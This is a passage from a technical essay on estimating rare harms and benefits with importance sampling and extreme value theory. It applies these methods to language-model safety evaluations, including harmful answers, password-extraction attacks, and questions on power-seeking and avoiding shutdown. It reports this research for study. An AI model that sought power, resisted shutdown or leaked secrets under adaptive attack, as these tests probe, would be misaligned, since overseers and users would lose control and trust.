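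The formula for nₑ does not include the outcomes, so it can rank proposals wrongly. For 890 tests of the three-outcome system, it gives about 710 effective tests for the one-in-ten design and 64 for the ideal single proposal, even though the ideal proposal has less than a quarter of the one-in-ten design's variance. A more useful check replaces each weight with the weighted benefit or weighted harm and calculates nₑ separately for each tail. In the one-in-ten design, this gives about 89 for harms, which is the expected number of large losses among the tests.

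None of these checks can detect a kind of case the tests never reach. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. The proposal distribution gives too little probability to some failures that the original system produces, so the rare test that finds one gets a very large weight. Until a test finds one, the weights look fine and the estimate is too low.

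Suppose a tenth of the large losses in the three-outcome system come from cases that look ordinary, so the one-in-ten design doesn't sample them more heavily. In 99.9% of audits with 890 tests, none of these losses will appear. In those audits, the estimate will average about −$1.20 instead of the true −$2, with an estimated standard error of about 90 cents. The true standard error is about $21, and reducing it to $1 would take about 400,000 tests. If more than a quarter of the large losses looked ordinary, a typical audit would show a profit.

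So how much this reduces the testing needed depends heavily on how well the tester can recognize dangerous cases in advance. A defensive mixture only partly solves this problem, because it finds unrecognized losses no faster than ordinary sampling.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on very small models with one, two or four layers. They used each method to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token (a word or part of one) the model's top choice. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once. Importance sampling generally did best. Fitting a distribution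 to the model's internal values and extrapolating came second, and both beat ordinary sampling.

Importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the rare output, and when the search fails, the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by applying multilevel splitting to the model's internal values instead of its inputs. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting performed better than the best extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly the same on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation could perform better because it tended to overestimate. That bias is cautious when the rare output is a harm, but it would make the system look better than it is when the rare output is a benefit.

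Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a full-sized model will answer a given request harmfully. Their brute-force test drew 10,000 answers per request, or over three million for each model. To reduce that number, they sampled from altered versions of each model that were more likely to answer harmfully, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model. They mixed the altered models with the original to limit the weights, and used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. The estimates generally matched the brute-force ones while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The approach also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

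The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, and a request with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer would be left out 37% of the time. They also report estimates as low as five in a trillion for individual requests, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm. Harmful answers to those requests may be that rare, or the altered model may have seldom produced the ones that the original is most likely to give. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

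Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. One of 25 rewordings, none of them designed to get around the safeguards, raised it to 28%. To estimate harm in use, evaluators therefore need to sample the ways people phrase a request, even when their estimate for one prompt is accurate.

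Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, measured how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text in either tail of a readability score, where text is unusually hard or easy to read. They sampled from tilted distributions, which multiply each story's probability by e^(−λφ), where φ is its readability score and λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt. To do this, they repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that produces the tilted distribution. They used ten strengths in each direction and combined the results with 200,000 ordinary stories.

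With the same budget of about 400 million tokens, ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million stories, with few or none in the tails. The tilted samples reached scores orders of magnitude rarer, with much narrower relative margins of error. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of these estimates.

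This kind of tilt would fail on uncapped dollar losses with a heavy tail (Dorman and colleagues capped their scores at 15). The tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so multiplying the probabilities by an exponential of the loss gives an infinite total. Tilting by the logarithm of the loss keeps the total finite if the tilt is not too strong, and turns a Pareto distribution into another with a smaller index.

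Evaluators who can't calculate weights may still be able to choose which prompts to retest. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 safety prompts to two models, collecting 5 answers per prompt and then 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate of unsafe answers, but they missed many of the prompts that could produce one.

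They then trained a classifier on the first round to predict which prompts with no failures would fail later. The top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. Ranking prompts by similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well for Qwen. The labels are imperfect, since the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 sampled answers.

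A ranking like this finds failures faster, but it can't give a failure rate for all prompts because the lower-ranked ones are never retested. Those prompts contained about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures. An evaluator who wants both faster discovery and an overall rate could retest the whole top tenth and a random twentieth of the rest, counting each failure in the random sample 20 times.

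## Estimating outcomes larger than any yet seen

Importance sampling requires extreme test cases, which are often impossible or too dangerous to produce. The evaluator must then use the largest outcomes on record to estimate how much larger later ones could be. Extreme value theory narrows the choice of curves to extend beyond the recorded data.

### Three families of extremes

The central limit theorem describes totals, and a similar theorem describes maxima. Take the largest of n independent outcomes, then shift and rescale it suitably. If its distribution settles down at all as n grows, it approaches

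G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)).

The ξ here is the same shape parameter as in the generalized Pareto distribution. Its sign separates three families:

- **Fréchet (ξ above 0):** power-law tails, such as the Pareto.
- **Gumbel (ξ = 0):** tails with no upper limit that fall faster than any power, such as the exponential, the normal and the lognormal. The formula becomes exp(−e^(−z)).
- **Weibull (ξ below 0):** tails that stop at an upper limit, such as the uniform distribution.

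One formula covers all three families, so the evaluator can estimate ξ from the data instead of choosing a family beforehand, as *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) notes.

The theorem describes a limit, though, and real data may be far from it, so a curve can fit the available data well and still extrapolate badly. Belzile and Davison (2026) point out in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that normal data approach the Gumbel limit so slowly that fits to them give a negative ξ in practice. For lognormal data, the shape is instead above its limit of zero. With σ = 2, it is about 0.62 around the one-in-100 level and still about 0.36 at one in a million. If an evaluator matched a generalized Pareto tail to this lognormal at the one-in-100 level and extended it, the estimated one-in-a-million outcome would be almost three times too large.

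### The level that one case in N exceeds

Suppose a share p of decisions exceeds the threshold u, and a generalized Pareto distribution with scale s and shape ξ describes the excesses. The probability of exceeding some larger amount x is then p(1 + ξ(x − u)/s)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for x gives the level that one decision in N exceeds on average:

x_N = u + (s/ξ)[(Np)^ξ − 1].

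If ξ is 0, the level is u + s × ln(Np). *Deviance Voronoi Residuals for Space-Time Point Process Models* (2024) uses the same formula for earthquake insurance.

For example, suppose a record contains 10,000 decisions, 1% of which lose more than $10,000, and the fitted scale is $5,000. The largest recorded loss should be near the level that one decision in 10,000 exceeds.

| Shape ξ | One in 10,000 | One in a million | One in a billion |
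|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | $25,000 | $31,000 | $34,000 |
| 0 | $33,000 | $56,000 | $91,000 |
| 0.2 | $48,000 | $143,000 | $613,000 |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | $1.0 million | $32 million |
| 0.8 | $253,000 | $9.9 million | $2.5 billion |

With 100 losses above the threshold and a shape ξ of 0.5, the standard error of ξ is about 0.15. A shape of 0.8, about two standard errors higher, raises the one-in-a-million loss tenfold. A shape of 0.2, about two standard errors lower, reduces it to $143,000. At the edge of the data, the losses estimated with shapes of 0.5 and 0.8 differ by a factor of only 2.5, so the record is too weak to separate the two shapes well.

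A fit with a higher ξ usually also has a lower scale, which narrows the gap a little. With a shape of 0.8 and a scale of $4,000, the one-in-a-million loss is $7.9 million. Belzile and Davison found that this effect was strong in summer rainfall at Padua from 1878 to 2016. Their estimates of ξ varied considerably with the threshold, but the estimated 100-year level hardly changed. However, a 100-year level lies within the span of a 139-year record, while the one-in-a-million loss is 100 times rarer than anything 10,000 decisions would be expected to show.

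A million decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one loss above the one-in-a-million level, so the one-in-N level is not a worst case, though it is easily misread as one. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) describes it as the expected worst case, but the expected largest loss is higher. In the example, the expected largest loss in a million decisions is $1.8 million at a shape of 0.5 and $45 million at 0.8. An evaluator who wants a level that a million decisions have only a 5% chance of exceeding needs an N of about 20 million, which gives $4.4 million at a shape of 0.5.

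### Forecasting failures that a test did not contain

Many tests of AI models record only whether a failure occurred. If none did, there are no amounts to fit. Jones and colleagues get around this by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of m test queries, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a p of one in a million.
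2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a forecast made on this scale can never imply a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and let S be the estimated share of queries that score at least as high as each of them. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the highest score among n queries in use, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)). (The published formula has the wrong sign for b.)

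In an invented example, the fitted line gives a p of one in a million for the one-in-100 query and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 query. −ln p therefore falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the line implies that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast p for the worst query is then about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

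A straight line on this plot is an exponential tail, so the method amounts to fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores with ξ fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by analogy with the smooth improvement of language models as training grows, and partly by the theorem on maxima. Neither argument is conclusive. The theorem allows two other families, and even a tail in the Gumbel family can curve on this plot. The main method they compare theirs with assumes that the scores are normally distributed (so −ln p is lognormal), and the normal distribution also belongs to the Gumbel family. Theory therefore gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, and the case for the straight line rests on how well it forecasts.

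They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

| | Straight line through the top ten | Lognormal fitted to all queries |
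|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for how often queries exceed a set probability, in powers of ten | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |

The straight line did better than the lognormal fit on every measure, because the lognormal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries. But the straight line's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

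Jones and colleagues treat underestimates as the dangerous errors, which is right for harms, but for benefits the dangerous errors are overestimates. A method that underestimates 34% of the time and overestimates in most other cases would usually make an evaluator too optimistic about rare successes.

They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. This risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the lognormal.

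A second set of experiments used ordinary instructions, such as telling the model to act as a sales or medical assistant, and multiple-choice questions about the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts for the worst instruction were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the lognormal. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test has made the unwanted answer the likelier one, and in those cases the average errors rose to 14 and 18 points respectively.

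The main experiments have two limitations. First, in most forecasts, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and looked for a key word anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have a p above one half. Second, their largest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses covers six. They expect the line to hold further out, but nobody has tested it there.

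Angell and colleagues made a related forecast using the probability of any harmful answer rather than of a fixed sentence. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, and it predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This task was much easier because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large and, since the split was random, nearly all of its queries were rewordings of requests in the first set.

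### Why forecasts fail when a kind of input is missing

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors of the straight-line method come from. They split the forecast minus the true highest score into three main parts:

- **The rank term** is noise from using a few top scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity is random and, on a logarithmic scale, greater on average. With ten scores, this makes forecasts too high on average.
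- **The curvature term** comes from a bend in the tail. If the tail of the scores is lighter than exponential, the forecast is too high, and if it is heavier, the forecast is too low.
- **The occupancy term** arises when use contains a rare, high-scoring kind of input that the test happened to miss. It always makes the forecast too low.

The rank term probably helps explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were underestimates. When use is 1,000 times as large as the test and the tail is perfectly straight, the term causes an average overestimate of about a third of the true rise in the highest score. A different rule for assigning rarities to the top scores removes this bias but not the noise.

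No change of formula removes the occupancy term. If a kind of input makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that M tests miss it and N uses contain it is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If a type of input occurs once in 10,000 cases, there is about a 90% chance that it will be absent from 1,000 tests but appear at least once in 100,000 uses. When that happens, the ten highest test scores all come from common inputs, and a line fitted to those scores describes only common inputs. A generalized Pareto fit to the same scores has the same problem.

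To see whether real prompts cause such errors, Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt based on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They then forecast the worst prompt's score from 44 other prompts, without extra training, for eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For every model, the forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

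Those factors overstate the usual error because they come from the worst size for each model. Forty-four prompts is also fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. With a similar score for Qwen3-0.6B, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts and slightly too high from 5,000. The result shows that a developer can't count on the overestimates that Jones and colleagues mostly found, but it doesn't show that the method always underestimates.

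### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

If a model's behaviour on common inputs contains little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, forecast the model's behaviour on the large set from its behaviour on the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

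A model could also become predictable by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks any adjustment that works by raising a risk score.

One test of this training method used a password game, in which a model must keep a secret while users try to extract it. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. The method cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, which reduced the typical error in the forecast probability from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of about 2. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut the squared error less than sixfold.

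The advantage was less clear in a simulated maze with rare layouts full of traps. The method cut the squared error 14-fold, while ordinary training for better performance cut it 15-fold. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold for the method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models, which replied mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. A version that changes the model as little as possible left ordinary replies normal and cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, which means the typical error fell by a factor of a little under two. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

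Training against a score can also make it a worse measure of danger. The password score depends only on the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter version. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

The larger limitation is that the training set must contain the rare kind of input. The new passwords and mazes were the same kinds as those in training. The method therefore helps a developer who knows about a rare danger and needs repeated forecasts from small tests, but there is no evidence that it helps with a danger nobody has thought of. The evaluator must also be able to retrain the system.

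### When extrapolation is justified

Extending a tail assumes that outcomes larger than any in the data follow the same pattern as the largest observed ones. The data can't confirm this, so the evaluator has to argue for it from knowledge of the system. Four conditions matter most, and each can hold for one tail but not the other.

**One mechanism should produce the outcomes across the whole range.** Suppose the system in the $10,000 example also has a software fault that costs $20 million once in 100,000 decisions. About 90% of records of 10,000 decisions would include no such loss. The fitted tail would then still give an estimate of $1.0 million for the one-in-a-million loss, although the true figure is at least $20 million.

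On the benefit side, the mechanism can change as a system searches harder for good results. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a model that produces k answers, from which a judge tries to pick the best. With a perfect judge, the squared error of the chosen answer falls as 1/k². With a poor enough judge, increasing k beyond some best value makes the result worse, because the choice increasingly reflects the judge's mistakes. Halder and Pehlevan derived these results in a simplified statistical model and also observed a best k when language models solved school mathematics problems. The gains from the first few answers are therefore a poor basis for predicting the gain from thousands.

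**The environment should be stable.** In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum also drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the later prompts from the other kinds. Before any training, the forecast's typical error rose from a factor of nearly 60 to about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. They prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount at the one-in-N level. When N is a million, a change affecting two inputs in a million is enough to cause this.

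Suppose the evaluator can put an upper limit on how much more common extreme cases will become in use. If losses of every large size will be at most five times as common, the evaluator can calculate the level for 5N instead of N. In the example with a shape of 0.5, this raises the one-in-a-million loss from $1.0 million to $2.2 million. For benefits, the cautious assumption is that large gains will become a fifth as common, so the evaluator should divide N by five. A benefit tail with the same numbers would then have a one-in-a-million gain of about $450,000.

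**These estimates assume that nobody is adapting to the system.** Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't change their queries in response to the model. But an attacker who finds a query that works can repeat and share it, and a one-in-a-million failure may then happen every day. Parulekar and Liu likewise warn that deliberate attacks can make rare failures much more common. Adaptation can also make large benefits more or less common. Users who find a very productive use of the system will repeat it, which makes large gains more common, while competitors who copy a profitable trading strategy will usually shrink its gains. An evaluator who ignores adaptation will therefore tend to underestimate harms, but may overestimate or underestimate benefits depending on who is adapting.

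**No physical or financial cap should lie between the data and the forecast.** A lender can't lose more than the loan, and its gain can't exceed the interest and fees. A fitted power law has neither limit. At a shape of 0.8, it gives a one-in-a-billion loss of $2.5 billion even if only $50 million is at stake. The data often can't reveal a cap, because a power law that stops at $50 million looks the same below $1 million as one that never stops. The evaluator has to find the limit in contracts, account balances or the size of the market, and use it in place of any higher fitted level.

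A forecast of extreme harms or benefits will be too high if it misses a cap on their size. Overestimating harms leads to excess caution, while overestimating benefits leads to recklessness. A cap may also protect only one party, as when bankruptcy limits the losses of a company's owners but not the harm to its customers.

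## Measuring rare, large benefits

People looking for large gains can often try many things, keep the few that work and drop the rest. The average attempt is then a poor measure of the whole effort. The evaluator needs to know how many attempts were made, their total cost, how much the best results are worth and whether anyone can tell a success from a failure.

### A few results can hold most of the value

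In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics that its model had found by working on about 4,000 open problems. That is a success rate of about 9%, but the results differ enormously in importance. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts at least three of them in the top class of theoretical interest. A random sample of 100 of the 4,000 problems would have a 93% chance of missing all three of those. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous result (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

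Theorems have no price, and their value may take years to appear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expects that some of their ideas would become useful once mathematicians understood them.

The cost of a success should include the cost of failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, the true cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, and $130,000 to $1.3 million for each of the top three results. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* complained that an earlier release gave the cost of the successes, about $2,000, but not of the failures.

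A few successes can account for most of a system's benefit even when the benefits aren't heavy tailed. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that redesigned an image classifier and raised its accuracy by 27 percentage points. The first change the agent kept produced about four fifths of the gain. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so each improvement leaves less room for the next, and there is little reason to expect further attempts to produce another gain that large.

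### Many small experiments or a few large ones

When most of the value comes from a few ideas, a company can test many ideas roughly or a few precisely. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the better choice depends on the tail of the distribution of the ideas' true effects.

In their model, a company has a fixed number of users to divide among experiments. Testing an idea on n users estimates its true effect with a normally distributed error that has standard deviation σ/√n. The company then adopts the idea if its expected effect is positive, given the test result and experience with similar ideas.

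Suppose the average idea is slightly harmful, so a company rejects ideas by default. If the distribution of effects has a thin tail, a small test is nearly worthless, because its result is too noisy to change that decision. If the tail is very heavy, even a small test can detect the largest effects, which make up most of the value. Adding users then reveals only smaller effects.

The dividing line is a tail index α of 3. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) give a short derivation in *A/B Testing*, an earlier draft. A company that adopts only ideas several standard errors above zero will catch nearly all true effects above some size a, which is proportional to 1/√n. The density of effects of size δ falls as δ^(−(α+1)), so the value of the effects above a is proportional to

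∫ δ × δ^(−(α+1)) dδ from a to infinity = a^(−(α−1))/(α − 1),

which grows as n^((α−1)/2). At α = 3, this is proportional to n, so dividing the users differently makes no difference. Halving the size of every test and doubling the number of ideas multiplies the total value by 2^((3−α)/2). That is a gain of 68% at α = 1.5 and a loss of half at α = 5.

This formula applies only to small tests. In very large tests, extra users add little, however heavy the tail. The model also assumes that the company has more ideas to test and that users are the only resource a test requires.

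The 2018 draft applies the model to 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging about 19 million users each. The estimated α was 1.15 for the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. It was between 0.84 and 1.32 for three other short-term measures, and about 4 for two long-term measures. Under the model, small tests are therefore better for some measures and large tests for others. Bing's engineers consider the long-term measures more important, but the experiments could hardly detect changes in them, so their estimated tails are less reliable.

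On the main measure, a test with one million users would capture about 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a passage from a later version, which reports that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. The passage also estimates that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise productivity by 17%.

The main weakness for measuring both tails is that the fitted distribution is symmetric, so it gives gains and losses the same tail index. The two tails appear to differ in the raw results. On the main measure, the largest estimated gain was 1.5% and the largest estimated loss 0.2%. On one of the other short-term measures, the largest gain was 5.9% and the largest loss 13%. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against extending the Bing results to newer products or to very different settings, such as anti-poverty programmes.

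### How far to trust an outstanding result

The best of many noisy results is usually partly luck, so its estimate tends to be too high. Statisticians correct for this by shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards what earlier experiments would lead us to expect. The distribution of true effects before a test is called the prior. If the prior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the estimate y has standard error s, the corrected estimate is

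μ + B(y − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + s²).

*Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes this as the standard approach. B doesn't depend on y, so the formula shrinks modest and very large results by the same proportion.

With a heavy-tailed prior, the proportion depends on the size of the result. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) compare a heavy-tailed prior with a normal one in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, using figures close to Bing's. The standard error is 0.0224%. The heavy-tailed prior is a Student t distribution with α of about 1.3. The normal prior has a standard deviation of 0.0182%, chosen to match the spread of the Bing data. With the normal prior, B is about 0.4.

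| Estimated gain | Standard errors above zero | Corrected, heavy-tailed prior | Corrected, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.4 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.6 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.7 | 0.142% | 0.059% |

Under the heavy-tailed prior, most ideas have almost no effect, so a result 2.4 standard errors above zero is probably mostly luck. Luck can't plausibly explain a result 6.7 standard errors above zero, so the correction hardly changes it. The normal prior gets both wrong. Its estimate for the modest result is twice as large as the heavy-tailed prior's, and it cuts the outstanding result by 60%. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) also warns that simple shrinkage tends to do poorly when most effects are near zero and a few are large.

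An evaluator who assumes a normal prior would also dismiss 60% of a large, real loss as bad luck. If the harm tail is heavier than the benefit tail, the evaluator should shrink a large estimated loss less than an equally large estimated gain.

All this assumes that errors have thin tails, but a few heavy users can make the distribution of an experiment's average far from normal, as the earlier A/B tests showed. If errors have a heavier tail than true effects do, a spectacular result is more likely to be an error and needs more shrinkage than a modest one. Faulty experiments cause the same problem, and a few can make thin-tailed effects look heavy tailed. Azevedo and colleagues therefore removed experiments with signs of faults, such as an unexpected difference in size between the two groups.

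It makes sense to retest the best results on new users before believing them. This takes fairly little extra testing, since there are only a few. The 2019 overview describes another method, which is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and see how well the result in one half predicts the result in the other.

### At least one success, or success every time

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one harmful action in an episode also gives the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. For p = 90% and k = 16, at least one success is practically certain, but the chance that all 16 succeed is about 19%.

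Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both for 18 AI models. They used 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate the expected results of 16 attempts per group, four at each question. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of the six answers, picked at random, are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of the six answers is wrong, this chance is one third.

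| Model | One attempt | At least one of 16 | All 16 | All 16, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

On the at-least-one measure, the four models look almost the same. On the all-16 measure, the best succeeds five times as often as the worst. (These aren't everyday failure rates, because the questions had to defeat at least one model to be included.)

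The last column is much too low because failures cluster on particular questions. On average, questions that a model got wrong all six times accounted for about half of the shortfall from 100% in the all-16 scores. Clustering also makes the formula for at least one success too optimistic. With four attempts at the same question, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of at least one right answer rises only from 97.8% to 97.9%, whereas independent attempts would make one almost certain. The scores for at least one success in 16 are near perfect partly because a right answer to any of the four questions counts. An evaluator should therefore measure both figures by repeating the attempts and counting the results, instead of calculating them from the single-attempt rate.

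The at-least-one measure suits a search for one valuable result, such as a proof. The all-k measure suits work in which every failure does damage, such as making payments. Evaluating a system with two heavy tails may require both, the first for finding a large gain and the second for avoiding a large harm over the same k attempts. Neither measures how large the gain or harm is.

### When a gain counts once and harms add up

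Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a result worth $1 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $5 million of harm. The result pays only once, since a second proof of the same theorem or a second discovery of the same drug adds little. The harm can happen again and again. The expected net value of k attempts is

$1 million × (1 − 0.999^k) − $500 × k.

One attempt is worth +$500, 1,000 attempts are worth about +$132,000, and 3,000 are worth about −$550,000. The total peaks at about $154,000 after 693 attempts, because each further attempt adds less than $500 of expected benefit. It turns negative at around 1,600 attempts. A favourable evaluation of 1,000 attempts therefore doesn't justify running 3,000. The problem may not be apparent from experience, because about 70% of runs of 3,000 attempts produce the $1 million and no harm.

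These figures assume that somebody can pick out a success for free, but only after all the attempts have finished. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| How people recognize a success | Up to 1,000 attempts | Up to 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At once, and they stop there | +$316,000 | +$475,000 |
| After all the attempts | +$132,000 | −$550,000 |
| Never, so they use one result at random | −$499,000 | −$1.5 million |

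If people stop at the first success, they make every attempt before the prize has been found. Each attempt is then worth +$500, so raising the limit always helps. An unreliable check can remove most of the benefit. Suppose it accepts every success but also 1% of failures, and people can use only one accepted result. Among 1,000 attempts there will be about ten false successes for each real one, so the expected benefit is about $91,000, against $500,000 of expected harm.

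Some fields, such as mathematics, have good ways to check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* pairs unsolved mathematical problems with programs that can test a proposed solution. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Even so, Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and that 14 others needed repairs. In business or medicine, recognizing a success may take years, and attempts usually continue in the meantime.

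The asymmetry also depends on what the attempts are for. If each one seeks a different $1 million prize, as when a model works on thousands of separate problems, the gains add up too and every attempt is worth +$500. Some harms, however, can happen only once, such as the bankruptcy of a particular firm.

### Judging a class of projects by its best members

Some philanthropists practise "hits-based giving", accepting that most of their grants will fail, since one great success can make up for the failures. They reason that the benefits of projects have a heavy tail while a failed project loses only its budget, so the best project largely determines the total value. The philosopher William MacAskill even claimed that a class of projects is worth roughly as much as its best member.

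Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea reply in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) that the arguments for a heavy benefit tail also support a heavy harm tail. One argument rests on examples of enormous successes, but there are examples of enormous failures too. Another is that nothing like market competition evens out the value of charitable projects, so nothing reliably closes the harmful ones either.

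They also argue that anyone pursuing a very valuable goal may crowd out someone who would have achieved it, a loss as large as the success would have been. They add that a project's effect is often the product of many independent factors, which tends to give the distribution of effects tails at least as heavy as a lognormal's. They conclude that a class of projects can do net harm even if almost all the projects in it do good.

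A group of projects can lose money overall even when almost all of them succeed and one produces a very large gain. Suppose that out of 1,000 projects, 998 gain $10,000 each, one gains $100 million and one loses $150 million. Then 99.9% of the projects make money, but together they lose about $40 million.

It is harder to say whether real classes look like this. The crowding-out argument shows that a large loss is possible, but not that it is as likely as an equally large gain. The argument from multiplied factors explains how large an effect is, but not why it is harmful, because a product of positive factors is always positive. If 5% of projects do harm, and their effects have the same distribution of sizes as the beneficial ones, the class still does good on average. The class would be net negative only if the average harm were more than 19 times the average benefit. A heavy harm tail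 makes that possible, but showing that it is true requires evidence about the harm tail.

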